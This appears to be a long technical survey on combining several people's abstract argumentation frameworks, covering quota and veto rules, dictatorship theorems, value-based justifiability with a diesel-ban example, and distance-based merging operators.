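The set {a, b, c} is admissible for every member. In the first group b defends a against d, the single member in the second row relies on c instead, and the rest see no attack to defend against. But only d → a reaches the quota. The members who accept this attack are split between b → d and c → d as the defence, so neither gets enough votes. Nothing attacks d in the resulting graph, so a has no defence and no admissible set can contain it.

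The quota rules are the only ones that satisfy all six axioms, so this result covers every rule that does. One of the axioms, neutrality, is redundant here. Chen and Endriss (2017) assumed it throughout *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, the conference version of the study, but the journal version derives it.

Given three arguments a, b and c with no attacks except possibly a → b and b → c, the set {a, c} is admissible unless b → c is present without a → b. Suppose a coalition is just strong enough to get b → c accepted. If its members report both attacks and everyone else reports none, then everyone finds {a, c} admissible, so a rule that preserves admissibility must accept a → b along with b → c. The same coalition is therefore strong enough to get a → b accepted. Repeating this step with other arguments reaches every possible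 attack, so the same coalitions can get any attack accepted, which is what neutrality requires of an independent rule. Chen and Endriss call a property contagious if it permits this derivation.

### Why protecting accepted arguments requires a dictator

The most natural requirement is that an argument acceptable to everybody stays acceptable to the group. Chen and Endriss prove that, with four or more arguments, any unanimous, grounded and independent rule that satisfies this requirement is a dictatorship. The result holds for the grounded, complete, preferred, stable, ideal and semi-stable semantics, whether "acceptable" means belonging to at least one extension or to all of them. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension, and a semi-stable extension is a complete extension that leaves a minimal set of arguments undecided.

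The proof uses a technique that Endriss and Grandi developed for graphs, following Arrow. It needs two features of the property to be preserved.

A property is implicative if there are some fixed background attacks and three further attacks such that accepting the first two forces the group to accept the third, while every other combination of the three is allowed. The acceptability of an argument c is an example. Let d → b be the background attack, and let the three further attacks be b → c, c → d and a → b. With only the first two, b, c and d form a cycle of attacks and none is acceptable. Adding a → b defeats b and makes c acceptable. In every other combination, c either has no attacker or has a defender that nothing attacks.

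A property is disjunctive if, for some fixed background set of attacks, it holds exactly when the group also accepts at least one of two further attacks. The acceptability of an argument d is one example. If the background is just c → d, then d is acceptable exactly when a → c or b → c is also present, since d needs at least one defender against c.

A coalition is winning if an attack passes when exactly its members support it. By independence, whether an attack passes depends only on who supports it. By neutrality, which follows from contagion as before, the winning coalitions are the same for every attack. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

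1. The whole panel wins, by unanimity, and the empty coalition loses, by groundedness. These two axioms also ensure that the group accepts the background attacks, which everyone reports, and nothing that nobody reports.
2. If two coalitions win, so does their overlap. Let the first coalition support the first attack of an implicative property, the second coalition the second attack, and only the members in both coalitions the third. Each member's graph has the property. The group accepts the first two attacks, so it must accept the third, which only the overlap supports.
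3. Of any coalition and its complement, at least one wins. Let the coalition support one attack of a disjunctive property and everyone else the other. Each member's graph has the property, so the group must accept one of the two attacks.
4. Take a winning coalition of the smallest possible size. If it had two or more members, pick one of them. By step 3, either she wins alone or everyone except her wins. In the second case, the overlap with the original coalition also wins, by step 2. Both cases give a smaller winning coalition, which is a contradiction. So the smallest winning coalition is one person.

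Every winning coalition must include this person, since otherwise its overlap with her would be empty and the empty coalition would win. Every coalition that includes her also wins, because its complement excludes her and so loses. The group's graph therefore always matches hers. Mathematicians call a family of coalitions with these closure properties an ultrafilter, and on a finite panel every ultrafilter consists of all the coalitions that include one particular member.

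The same technique covers several other properties. The next table collects them, together with the two veto results that need a different proof.

| What every member's graph has | Rules that preserve it | Fewest arguments for the result | Axioms assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given set is conflict-free | every grounded rule | any number | groundedness |
| A given set is admissible | only nomination | 4 | all but neutrality |
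| A given argument is acceptable | only dictatorships | 4 | unanimity, groundedness, independence |
| A given set is the grounded or ideal extension | only dictatorships | 4 | the same three |
| A given set is a complete, preferred or semi-stable extension | only dictatorships | 5 | the same three |
| The ideal extension is non-empty | only dictatorships | 4 | the same three |
| Every preferred extension is stable | only dictatorships | 4 | the same three |
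| The grounded extension is non-empty | only rules with a veto | as many as members | neutrality, independence |
| There are no cycles | only rules with a veto | as many as members | neutrality, independence |

The list of impossibilities omits stable extensions because nomination preserves them. A stable extension attacks every argument outside it. Nomination keeps all those attacks and adds no conflict inside the extension.

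Besides removing neutrality from the dictatorship theorems, the journal version added the ideal and semi-stable semantics, distinguished acceptance in some extension from acceptance in all, and lowered the bound for preserving grounded extensions from five arguments to four. It also proved the results for preferred and complete extensions, which were only conjectured in 2017. Chen and Endriss suspect that the bounds on the number of arguments cannot be lowered further, but have not shown this in every case. They have shown it for acceptability under the grounded semantics, which strict majority preserves when there are three arguments.

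### How far the theorems apply to shared values

All these theorems assume that members may report any attacks between the arguments. Experts who share a value-based framework can only delete attacks from a fixed list, and only in patterns that their rankings allow. This difference matters in the diesel debate, which has six arguments, above the bound of four. Chen and Endriss leave value-based frameworks to future work.

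Suppose a panel with an odd number of members unanimously accepts the ban. Majority voting on attacks could reject the ban only if one majority ranked fairness above the environment, so that B defeats A, and another ranked the economy above fairness, so that F defeats C. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would therefore rank the economy above fairness and fairness above the environment. She would reject the ban, contrary to the assumption. Similar reasoning covers the other five arguments, so majority voting preserves unanimous acceptance throughout this debate without making anyone a dictator.

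The protection is fragile, though. Add two arguments about the budget:

- H: The city has a surplus. (EV)
- K: The surplus must go towards repairing bridges. (IE)

H attacks F and K attacks H. Three new members vote as follows, and all three accept the ban.

| Ranking | K → H | F → C | B → A | Why she accepts the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV ≻ SF ≻ ER ≻ IE | fails | succeeds | succeeds | The surplus can pay for subsidies. |
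| IE ≻ EV ≻ ER ≻ SF | succeeds | succeeds | fails | The environment outweighs the artisans' complaint. |
| IE ≻ SF ≻ EV ≻ ER | succeeds | fails | succeeds | Fairness justifies the subsidies whatever they cost. |
| Majority | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | |

In the majority graph, the bridges use up the surplus, which leaves no money for subsidies, so the artisans' complaint stands and the ban falls. The group therefore rejects the ban even though every member accepts it. This can happen because the case against the ban now has three disputed steps, and three majorities, unlike two, need not have a member in common. A Condorcet cycle is not the cause, since the ranking IE ≻ EV ≻ SF ≻ ER produces exactly this graph. Longer debates offer more chains of this sort, so the small case should not reassure a designer much.

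### Cycles and vetoes

Members whose graphs have no cycles, and so give one definite answer, will want the group's graph to have none either, but majority voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one member reports a → b and b → c, another b → c and c → a, and a third c → a and a → b. Each graph is a chain and has a non-empty grounded extension. Each attack has two of the three votes, so the group's graph contains all three. They form a cycle, so the grounded extension of the group's graph is empty.

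Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari (2008), in *Aggregation of Attack Relations*, were the first to bring social choice theory to this problem. To prevent cycles in the group's graph, they propose a qualified majority, under which an attack can pass only with the support of a named member. The group's graph then contains only attacks that are also in hers, so if hers has no cycles, the group's has none either. In their analysis, a rule that prevents cycles while respecting unanimity, monotonicity, independence and non-dictatorship requires the whole panel to be decisive, along with any coalition that contains a decisive one. No single member may be decisive alone, but at least one must belong to every decisive coalition. Such a member cannot impose an attack alone but can block any attack. *Collective argumentation*, a later survey co-written by two of the three, calls these members hidden dictators.

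The survey recounts their example of three doctors with three diagnoses, a, b and c, each requiring a different therapy. The first doctor thinks that a defeats b and b defeats c. The second thinks that a and b both defeat c, and the third that a defeats c and c defeats b. A majority vote yields a → c and b → c. If the second and third doctors hold vetoes, only a → c remains. Either way, the panel rejects c and accepts both a and b, although the first doctor thinks their therapies shouldn't be combined. The doctors therefore still have to choose a treatment, even though the graph has no cycles.

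Chen and Endriss show that someone must hold a veto whenever the rule is neutral and independent and there are at least as many arguments as members. A ring of k attacks is forbidden, but any part of it is allowed. If k winning coalitions had no member in common, each could support a different attack in the ring, and the group would accept the whole ring even though no member did. So any k winning coalitions must share a member. If no one in a group of n members belonged to every winning coalition, we could choose, for each member, a winning coalition that excludes them, giving at most n coalitions with no common member. So when k is at least n, some member belongs to every winning coalition and has a veto. The same proof covers the requirement that the grounded extension be non-empty, because a ring through all the arguments leaves none without an attacker. Conversely, giving any one member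 a veto is enough to preserve both acyclicity and a non-empty grounded extension.

A large panel with a short debate can avoid cycles without requiring unanimity. With 100 members and six arguments, a quota of 84 is enough. At most 16 members oppose any accepted attack, so at most 96 oppose at least one attack in a cycle of six. The remaining four would have to accept the whole cycle, which is impossible if no member's own attacks form a cycle. More generally, if the longest possible cycle has k attacks, any quota above (k − 1)/k of the panel rules out cycles. When the members share a framework, only cycles in that framework count. The longest cycle in the diesel framework consists of the two attacks between F and G, so a strict majority is enough.

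Dropping neutrality also avoids the veto result. Tohmé and colleagues made their claim without assuming neutrality, but Chen and Endriss point out that the result fails if the rule may treat attacks differently. With two members and two arguments, for example, a rule can accept a → b if either member supports it and b → a only if both do. This rule never creates a cycle and gives nobody a general veto. But someone has to decide in advance which attack is easier to accept, which is awkward if the panel met to choose between those attacks.

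Letting specialists decide certain attacks, such as an economist deciding whether F defeats C, also gives up neutrality, but with better reason. Li found that this too leads to a conflict, analogous to Amartya Sen's paradox about individual rights. If two members each have the final say over at least one pair of arguments, no rule can handle every profile, respect unanimity and always return a graph with a stable extension.

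### Giving up independence

Of the three axioms behind the dictatorship theorems, independence is the best one to drop. Without unanimity, the panel could reject an attack that everyone counts as a success, and without groundedness, it could accept one that nobody does. Chen and Endriss note that independence lets the panel settle one attack at a time, which keeps the procedure easy to understand and compute. But it also causes the problem in the admissibility example, where an independent rule counts the votes for d → a without regard to the answer each of those voters has to d.

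One way to keep such connections intact is to return the entire graph submitted by one member. Lisowski and colleagues mention these representative-voter rules as a way to keep the result a defeat graph. The rules preserve every property in the table because the chosen graph has any property that all the submitted graphs share. The representative can change from one profile to the next, so the rule need not be a dictatorship. Distance-based rules also drop independence, but they may return a graph that nobody submitted.

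Müller, Istenič Urh and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Cycle*, found the same advantage in a related setting. Group members rank the arguments that lie on cycles, and the group's combined ranking determines which attacks within the cycles to delete. When four or more arguments lie on cycles, Borda's rule, Kemeny's rule and every other rule in their two broad families can reject an argument that every member accepts, or accept one that every member rejects. Rules that return one member's ranking never do either.

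A sensible choice of representative is the member whose graph differs least from the others. In the extended debate with the surplus and the bridges, any representative would accept the ban, since all three members do. In the original panel, Expert 1's graph differs from the other two by 4 attacks in total, Expert 2's by 5 and Expert 3's by 7, so the panel adopts Expert 1's graph and rejects the ban. The rule preserves any conclusion that all members agree on, but it can overturn one that two-thirds of them accept.

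It also lets irrelevant opinions affect the result. If Expert 1 moved infrastructure to the top of her ranking, she would no longer think that F defeats E. Her total and Expert 2's would both rise to 6. If a tie-break then favoured Expert 2, the ban would pass because Expert 1 had changed her vote about charging stations.

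## Keeping the group's defeat graph explainable by one value ordering

A panel that votes on attacks can end up with a defeat graph that no ordering of the values produces. This happened when Expert 2 moved the environment above the economy. In that cyclic panel's majority graph, B defeats A, F defeats C and G defeats F, so the group ranks fairness above the environment, the economy above fairness, and the environment above the economy. Lisowski and colleagues call a collective defeat graph justifiable if some ordering of the values, applied to the shared framework, produces it. They ask which voting rules guarantee that the group's graph is justifiable, as each expert's own graph is.

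With a justifiable graph, the city can give its residents one ranking as its reason, just as it can after merging the orderings. It can also apply the ranking to new arguments. If a resident raises one about fairness next year, the ranking determines which attacks on it succeed, whereas with only a list of successful attacks, the panel would have to vote again.

A city that only has to explain its conclusions could use a weaker standard. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, distinguish between reproducing a defeat graph and reproducing only its extensions. No value ordering reproduces the cyclic panel's defeat graph, but every ordering with ER above EV reproduces its extension, {A, C, E, G}. Any ordering the city cites will still contradict at least one of the panel's majority votes. The graph that the unanimity rule gave the original panel fails both standards, because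 the group accepts F and G together, and under any strict ranking one of them defeats the other.

### Testing a graph against a fixed framework

Once the panel has settled the attacks and the value of each argument, testing a graph is easy. The graph may contain only attacks from the framework, and it must contain every attack between arguments with the same value, since no ranking can block those. Every other attack a → b in the framework gives one constraint on the ranking:

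- if the graph keeps a → b, then val(a) ≻ val(b);
- if the graph drops a → b, then val(b) ≻ val(a).

The graph is justifiable exactly when these constraints contain no cycle. A cycle would require some value to rank above itself. If there is no cycle, the constraints always extend to a full strict ordering, and that ordering produces the graph.

The diesel framework, without the original's argument D, has six attacks (B → A, C → B, F → C, F → E, F → G and G → F). There are 64 ways to choose which attacks to keep, but only 12 of the resulting graphs are justifiable, meaning that some value ordering produces them. Of the five voting rules compared on the original panel, three produce a graph that is not among these 12.

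| Graph | Constraints on the ranking | Justifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | EV ≻ ER and ER ≻ EV, among others | no |
| Majority | EV ≻ SF ≻ ER, EV ≻ IE | yes |
| Unanimity | EV ≻ ER and ER ≻ EV, among others | no |
| Majority with a veto for Expert 2 | EV ≻ ER ≻ SF, EV ≻ IE | yes |
| Majority with a veto for Expert 3 | EV ≻ ER and ER ≻ EV, among others | no |
| Majority on the cyclic panel | EV ≻ SF ≻ ER ≻ EV, EV ≻ IE | no |

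A strict ranking always keeps exactly one of the two attacks between F and G, but the three rules that fail on the original panel either keep both or drop both.

A group's graph can pass the test and still give an unacceptable result. In the extended debate about the surplus and the bridges, the group's graph was justifiable, but the group rejected a ban that every member accepted.

### Explaining a whole panel

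Sometimes the values are unrecorded, and an observer sees only the members' graphs. In *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017) ask when shared facts and personal values could explain such a set of graphs, or profile. They call a profile rationalisable if one master framework, one assignment of values to arguments and a preference order for each member can produce every graph in it. The members may know different arguments. They may also be indifferent between two values or leave them uncompared, and in either case attacks between arguments with those values succeed.

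Even a short exchange can fail this test. Suppose one member holds that a defeats b, another that b defeats a, and a third that neither defeats the other. The master framework must contain both attacks, because preferences can only remove attacks. The third member would then have to rank each value above the other, which is impossible. Airiau and colleagues suggest that an online debating platform could run the test during the debate and ask the third member whether she really sees no conflict. If the test fails, different rankings alone cannot explain the members' disagreement. They may read the arguments differently, or disagree about which values the arguments promote.

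If the number of values is unlimited, the observer can run the test in polynomial time. She takes the union of all reported attacks as the master framework, since extra attacks could only make the profile harder to explain. She gives every argument its own value, which leaves the most freedom, and then checks each member separately. The attacks that a member drops must not form a cycle, and the preferences they force must not remove an attack that the member keeps. For example, a member who drops a → b and b → c ranks c's value above b's and b's above a's, so that member cannot keep a → c. The test still takes polynomial time if the attacks, the value assignment or both are known in advance.

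An explanation with as many values as arguments reveals little about anyone's priorities, so the observer may prefer to limit the number of values. With a limit of three or more, the problem becomes NP-complete, and no known method solves every case quickly. The proof starts from graph colouring, in which linked nodes must get different colours. Each node becomes an argument and each link becomes an attack. Each pair of arguments also gets a member who knows only those two and reports no attack. If the pair is linked, she must rank one argument's value strictly above the other's, so the two values differ. An explanation with k values therefore exists exactly when k colours are enough.

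This proof relies on members who know different arguments. Airiau and colleagues leave open whether the problem is equally hard when everyone knows the same ones, as on the diesel panel. They give a polynomial method for that case when there are at most two values, and another for limits that are below the number of arguments by only a fixed amount.

With strict rankings, the observer can no longer check the members separately. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x. A member who accepts all three attacks must assign all three arguments the same value, since otherwise her ranking would be cyclic. A second member, who drops only x → y, must rank y's value above x's. Each member's graph can be explained on its own, but no single assignment of values explains both. If ties were allowed, the first member could be indifferent between three different values.

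Sadowski and Chudziak solve this strict version in polynomial time. Their graphs represent different circumstances rather than different people (a safety argument may defeat a cost argument during an incident but not in routine planning), but the mathematics is the same. The algorithm first gives every argument its own value and works out which rankings each graph forces. Whenever one graph's forced rankings form a cycle, it merges the values on that cycle. If any graph drops an attack between two arguments that now share a value, there is no explanation. Otherwise, it repeats these steps until no cycles remain.

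They also measured how often randomly generated graphs have such an explanation. With three arguments, 54.9% of single graphs did, but only 10.5% of pairs and 1.51% of triples. With five arguments, about 0.003% of pairs did. People with real values do not submit random graphs, so these rates don't measure how often actual panels would pass. But they suggest that when a panel does pass, it is rarely by luck.

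### Why no quota is safe

Lisowski and colleagues prove that no quota keeps the group's graph justifiable in every debate, a question the diesel examples leave open. Suppose there are n members and a ring of n arguments with distinct values, in which each argument attacks the next and aₙ attacks a₁. Member i accepts only the attack by aᵢ on the next argument. Her graph is justifiable because she can rank the next argument's value lowest and each later value round the ring higher than the one before, ending with the value of aᵢ.

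Each attack now has one vote, so under any quota of two or more the group drops them all. A single value ordering could explain this only if every argument's value ranked above its attacker's. Around the ring, this would rank the value of a₁ above itself, which no ordering allows.

With a quota of one, two members with opposite rankings can produce a defeat graph that no strict value ranking explains. If a and b attack each other, the member who ranks a's value higher keeps only a → b, and the other keeps only b → a. The group then keeps both attacks, whereas a strict ranking would remove one of them.

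Lisowski and colleagues conclude that any rule that always keeps the graph justifiable must violate anonymity, monotonicity or independence. They rely on the characterisation of quota rules in Endriss and Grandi's *Graph Aggregation* (2016), but these axioms allow a separate quota for each attack. A single quota for all attacks also requires neutrality. The difference matters in very small debates. With two members and two arguments that attack each other, a rule can require one vote for a → b and two for b → a. If the arguments promote different values, exactly one attack passes whatever the members submit, so the graph is always justifiable and the rule satisfies all three axioms. Once three values conflict with one another, separate quotas can no longer guarantee a justifiable graph, at least if the group respects unanimous votes, but showing this takes a different proof.

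### Arrow's theorem for defeat graphs

In the diesel debate, majority voting preserved every unanimous acceptance without making anyone a dictator. But Lisowski and colleagues show that a rule for justifiable profiles that satisfies unanimity and independence is dictatorial if it always returns a justifiable graph. They prove this by turning a rule for graphs into a rule for rankings and then applying Arrow's theorem.

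1. Take three values and one argument for each, and let every argument attack the other two. Under a strict ranking, exactly one of the two attacks between any pair succeeds, namely the one from the argument with the higher-ranked value. Each ranking therefore has its own defeat graph, and anyone who sees the graph can recover the ranking.
2. Let g be a rule for graphs that meets the conditions. Define a rule f for rankings as follows: encode the members' rankings as graphs, apply g, and recover the ranking from the result. The last step always works because g returns a justifiable graph.
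3. If every member ranks v above w, every graph contains the attack from v's argument on w's. By unanimity, g keeps this attack, so f ranks v above w. Thus f satisfies unanimity.
4. Whether f ranks v above w depends only on whether g keeps that one attack. By independence, this depends only on which members support the attack, and these are the members who rank v above w. Thus f satisfies independence.
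5. By Arrow's theorem, f is a dictatorship. Since every graph here encodes a ranking, g always returns the dictator's graph.

Few real debates have every argument attacking every other, but the diesel debate has enough attacks for the same proof to work. At least one attack links each pair of values among EV, SF and ER, so a justifiable graph determines their order. Some of these attacks run in only one direction, so the proof also needs groundedness. For example, when every member ranks the environment above fairness, nobody supports B → A, and groundedness requires the group to drop it. With groundedness added, one expert must control every attack among the three values. The panel can still decide F → E by majority vote, because infrastructure conflicts only with the economy and so cannot be part of a cycle.

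A panel that wants a justifiable graph without a dictator must therefore give up independence or unanimity. Returning the graph of a representative member and merging the orderings with a rule such as Borda's both give up independence.

### One graph, several orderings

Merging the orderings always yields a justifiable graph. But a defeat graph often fits several orderings, and the group's conclusion can depend on which of them a member holds.

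Expert 2's graph, for example, fits both her real ranking, EV ≻ ER ≻ SF ≻ IE, and the ranking EV ≻ ER ≻ IE ≻ SF. Lisowski and colleagues compare the Borda results.

| Expert 2's last two values | EV | SF | ER | IE | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF ≻ IE | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | rejected |
| IE ≻ SF | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | accepted, if the tie-break favours ER |

In the second case, fairness and the environment tie at 4. The tie-break puts ER first, which blocks B → A, and the panel accepts the ban. All three experts submit the same defeat graphs as before.

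The problem does not depend on the tie-break. If the panel had two members like Expert 1, two like Expert 2, and Expert 3, fairness would beat the environment by 7 points to 6. If both members like Expert 2 then swapped their last two values, the environment would win by 6 to 5. Kemeny's rule has a similar problem on the original panel. After the swap, two of the three experts rank infrastructure above fairness, and this creates a majority cycle among SF, ER and IE. Three orderings then tie for the fewest contradictions, and they do not all lead to the same result on the ban.

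Lisowski and colleagues call a preference aggregation rule interpretation independent if profiles of orderings with the same defeat graphs always lead to the same collective graph. They prove that a rule has this property exactly when it satisfies independence.

For one direction, a member keeps an attack a → b between arguments with different values exactly when she ranks a's value higher. The members' graphs therefore show who is on which side of every comparison that affects an attack, and an independent rule decides those comparisons from this information alone. For the other direction, suppose a rule is not independent. Then there are two profiles in which the same members rank v above w, but the group ranks v above w in only one of them. Consider a framework in which an argument for v and an argument for w attack each other, with no other attacks. The members' defeat graphs are the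 same under both profiles, but the group's graphs differ.

Together with Arrow's theorem, this means that with three or more values, every unanimous rule except a dictatorship sometimes gives different results for identical graphs. This cannot happen in a framework with at most two values, or in one where every pair of values has at least one attack between them, because each graph then fits only one ordering. The diesel framework does not qualify, because two pairs have no attack between them: infrastructure and fairness, and infrastructure and the environment.

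The equivalence also depends on strict rankings. Lisowski gives a counterexample with two members and an independent rule, under which the group ranks one value at least as high as another when every member does. The first member ranks b's value above a's and so drops the attack a → b. The second keeps it, either because she is indifferent between the values or because she refuses to compare them. Her graph is the same in both cases, but the attack fails if she is indifferent, because the group then ranks b's value higher, and succeeds if she refuses to compare, because the group then reaches no ranking.

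### Retrieving orderings from the graphs

Lisowski and colleagues propose a repair that combines the two routes. The members submit only their defeat graphs, and the panel does the rest:

1. A selector, chosen in advance, assigns each member an ordering that produces her graph.
2. A preference aggregation rule, such as Borda's, merges these orderings.
3. The panel applies the merged ordering to the shared framework and obtains the collective defeat graph.

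Airiau and colleagues had already suggested much the same for profiles that pass their test, with Kemeny's rule in the second step.

The result is always justifiable, and because the selector is fixed, the same individual graphs always produce the same collective graph. The procedure is therefore a rule for aggregating graphs. It inherits unanimity from the preference rule. Lisowski and colleagues say the same of anonymity, but this holds only if the selector treats members alike. If it could assign different orderings to two people with the same graph, swapping two members' graphs might change the outcome. The procedure loses independence unless the preference rule has it, so it does not conflict with the theorem about dictators.

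Members no longer have to state their values, which was one reason to have them vote on attacks. The privacy they gain depends on the debate. The graphs of Experts 1 and 2 each fit three orderings, but Expert 3's graph fits only SF ≻ ER ≻ EV ≻ IE. Anyone who knows the framework can therefore recover her entire ranking from her graph.

The panel must choose the value-based framework, the selector, the preference rule and the tie-break before it can use the procedure. The selector is the hardest of these to defend, because nine profiles of orderings fit the experts' graphs and nothing in the graphs favours one profile over another. Under Borda's rule, fairness ranks above the environment in seven of the profiles, and the ban fails. The two values tie in the other two profiles, so if the selector picks one of those, the tie-break determines whether the ban fails.

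A designer could avoid the choice by giving each value its average Borda score over all the orderings that fit a member's graph. On this panel the averages add up to 7 for EV, 5 for SF, 4 for ER and 2 for IE, which happen to match the totals from the experts' real rankings. The ban then fails, and no tie-break is needed. But averaging treats all the fitting orderings as equally likely, which nobody has checked with the experts.

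The choice of framework can also affect the outcome, even when the frameworks all explain the same graphs. Lisowski and colleagues prove that with four or more values, any unanimous and non-dictatorial preference rule will sometimes give an outcome that depends on which framework is used. In the diesel debate, the panel could say that building charging stations promotes economic viability. F and E would then share a value, so F → E would succeed for everyone, as it already does for all three experts. Their graphs would stay the same, but each would fit exactly one ranking of the three remaining values. Borda's rule would give EV 4 points, SF 3 and ER 2, and the ban would fail whichever selector or tie-break the panel chose.

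## Merging argumentation frameworks by distance

A panel can look for a complete framework that differs as little as possible from those its members submitted, instead of working from votes or value orderings. Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007) developed this approach in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*. Their method expands each member's framework to cover every argument that anyone has raised, then finds the frameworks closest to the expanded ones. If several are equally close, it works out what the group accepts from them. An earlier version, *Merging Argumentation Systems* (Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues, 2005), describes the outcome as that of an ideal negotiation in which everybody discloses everything. Designers could therefore judge a real negotiation protocol by how close its outcome is to the merged result.

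### Members who know different arguments

Suppose one resident has heard only arguments A (cities should ban diesel cars) and B (artisans cannot afford new cars), while another has heard only B and C (the state can subsidise electric cars). The first accepts B and rejects the ban. The second has no opinion on the ban. No vote on their conclusions could pass the ban, even though between them they know that C defeats B, the only objection to A. Coste-Marquis and colleagues use a similar case to argue that a group should combine attacks rather than conclusions.

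A partial framework represents incomplete knowledge by giving every ordered pair of arguments one of three marks: attack, no attack or unknown. A completion replaces each "unknown" with "attack" or "no attack", so a partial framework with k unknown pairs stands for 2ᵏ ordinary frameworks.

When a member expands her framework, she keeps her view of every pair she already knew. If she knew both arguments and reported no attack, that counts as a denial. For pairs that involve a new argument she needs a policy, and the one that Coste-Marquis and colleagues study is the consensual expansion:

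- If everyone who knows both arguments reports the attack, she adopts it.
- If those who know both arguments disagree, she marks the attack as unknown.
- In all other cases, including when nobody knows both arguments, she records no attack.

Both residents end up with C → B and B → A, and the group accepts the ban. Whenever no two members contradict each other about an attack, the merged framework is the union of the frameworks they submitted. Taking the union would be a poor rule when members do contradict each other, because one member could impose an attack that 999 others deny.

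The consensual expansion makes sense if members trust one another's information, but a defeat graph also contains value judgments. Suppose Experts 1 and 2 had never heard G, the argument that health matters more than the economy. Expert 3 thinks G defeats F and F does not defeat G, and the other two would adopt both verdicts. The panel would then reject F and accept the ban, even though Experts 1 and 2 rank the economy above the environment and would have dismissed G's attack had they heard it. Coste-Marquis and colleagues also let a member work out missing attacks herself when the attack relation is derived from something more basic. A value ranking could be that basis here, although they leave merging audiences to future work.

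### The closest frameworks

The edit distance between two frameworks adds up their differences over all ordered pairs of arguments. A pair contributes 0 if the frameworks agree on it, 1 if the attack is present in one and ruled out in the other, and ½ if the attack is unknown in only one. The three diesel experts know the same arguments, so the distance between any two of them is the number of attacks they disagree about. This is 1 for Experts 1 and 2, 3 for Experts 1 and 3, and 4 for Experts 2 and 3.

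Each candidate framework has a list of distances, one for each member, and the panel needs a way to compare these lists. It can minimise the sum of the distances or the largest distance. It can also use leximax, which compares the largest distances first, then the second largest if those are equal, and so on.

Minimizing the sum of the distances gives the same result as majority voting. Each attack adds to the total separately, so the total is smallest when each attack is decided as most members would decide it. On the diesel panel, the result is Expert 1's graph, at distances 0, 1 and 3 from the experts, and the ban fails. Minimizing the sum can therefore also reject a ban that every member accepts, as majority voting did in the extended debate.

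The maximum protects Expert 3 more. Her graph and Expert 2's differ in four attacks, so a framework within distance 2 of both must match each graph on exactly two of those attacks and keep everything on which the graphs agree. Six frameworks meet these conditions. Three keep B → A and are also within distance 2 of Expert 1's graph, while the other three are at distance 3 from it.

| Change to the majority graph | Distances to Experts 1, 2, 3 | Preferred extensions | Ban | Fits a strict value ordering |
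|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the result under the sum) | 0, 1, 3 | {B, F} | rejected | yes |
| Drop F → C | 1, 2, 2 | {A, C, F} | accepted | yes |
| Drop F → G | 1, 2, 2 | {B, F, G} | rejected | no |
| Add G → F | 1, 2, 2 | {B, F} and {A, C, E, G} | unsettled | no |

The maximum returns the last three frameworks, and leximax cannot break the tie because their distances are the same. Adding G → F restores the original framework, as the nomination rule did, and dropping F → G makes the panel accept both F and G, as the unanimity rule did.

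Coste-Marquis and colleagues allow the panel to restrict the candidates in advance, for instance to frameworks without cycles. This removes the framework with G → F, but the other two still give different outcomes for the ban. Restricting the candidates to graphs that a strict ordering of values can produce works better here, because it leaves only the graph without F → C. The ban then passes, and the panel can explain that it ranks fairness above the economy and the economy above the environment. When distances are summed, the same restriction changes nothing, because Expert 1's graph already fits such an ordering. The outcome therefore depends on whether the panel cares more about total disagreement or about its most dissatisfied member.

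The restriction does matter under the sum on the cyclic panel, whose majority graph fits no ordering. Among the graphs that do fit one, Expert 2's and Expert 3's tie for the smallest total distance, 5, and both lead to the ban. On the same panel, Kemeny's rule left a three-way tie that included an ordering against the ban. Kemeny's rule counts each comparison of two values once, whereas the edit distance counts attacks, and two attacks (F → G and G → F) depend on how the economy compares with the environment. People can therefore give a comparison more weight by raising more arguments that depend on it, which seems hard to justify.

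The operators also differ in how much computation they need. If everyone knows the same arguments, minimising the sum only requires counting votes on each attack, although k tied attacks produce 2ᵏ frameworks. Minimising the maximum is NP-hard, because each framework can be written as a string of zeros and ones, which makes the task the closest-string problem from coding theory. Minimising the sum is also NP-hard if the result must be a graph that fits a value ordering, because the problem amounts to Kemeny's rule when there is one argument per value and every attack is present.

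### Accepting arguments when several frameworks tie

Even the sum can return several frameworks. Suppose only Expert 1 had not heard G. Experts 2 and 3 disagree about F → G and G → F, so Expert 1 marks both attacks as unknown, and each has one supporter and one opponent. The sum then returns four frameworks, one for each combination of including or omitting the two attacks. The ban passes in one, fails in two and remains unsettled in the fourth.

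Coste-Marquis and colleagues give three definitions of what a group accepts in such cases. Each starts from a semantics that determines the acceptable sets within a single framework. A set of arguments is then

- sceptically jointly acceptable if every resulting framework has an acceptable set that contains it;
- jointly acceptable by majority if at least half of them do;
- credulously jointly acceptable if at least one does.

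If the acceptable sets are the preferred extensions of the three frameworks obtained with the maximum, only {F} is sceptically acceptable, so the panel agrees only that there is no money. By majority it can accept {A, C}, which two of the frameworks support, but it can equally accept {B, F}, which contains the complaint against the ban. The definition yields positions that the group could defend but no way to choose between them, so it is of limited help to a city that has to decide. With grounded extensions, only F has a majority, so neither the ban nor the artisans' complaint is accepted by majority.

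### What the operators guarantee

In 2012 Dunne, Marquis and Wooldridge proposed a set of axioms for combining frameworks, most of which they adapted from social choice theory. Besides anonymity, the list contains:

- Non-triviality: the group has a non-empty extension, either always or whenever every member has one.
- Decisiveness: the group has exactly one non-empty extension, with the same two versions.
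- Unanimity and majority: the group adopts whatever all members, or more than half of them, agree on.
- Closure: the group adopts nothing that no member proposed.

Each of the last two items is a family of axioms, with separate versions for attacks, whole extensions, arguments in at least one extension, and arguments in every extension.

Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic checked the existing operators against this list in *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks* (2015). They added one axiom, identity, which requires the group to return any framework that all its members submit. The sum satisfies anonymity, identity, and the attack versions of unanimity, majority and closure. Leximax satisfies the same axioms except majority. Neither satisfies non-triviality, decisiveness, or any unanimity, majority or closure axiom about extensions or accepted arguments.

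The qualified voting rule of Tohmé and colleagues does worse on unanimity. An attack passes only if it has more support than its reverse, so if everyone believes that two arguments attack each other, the group's framework contains neither attack.

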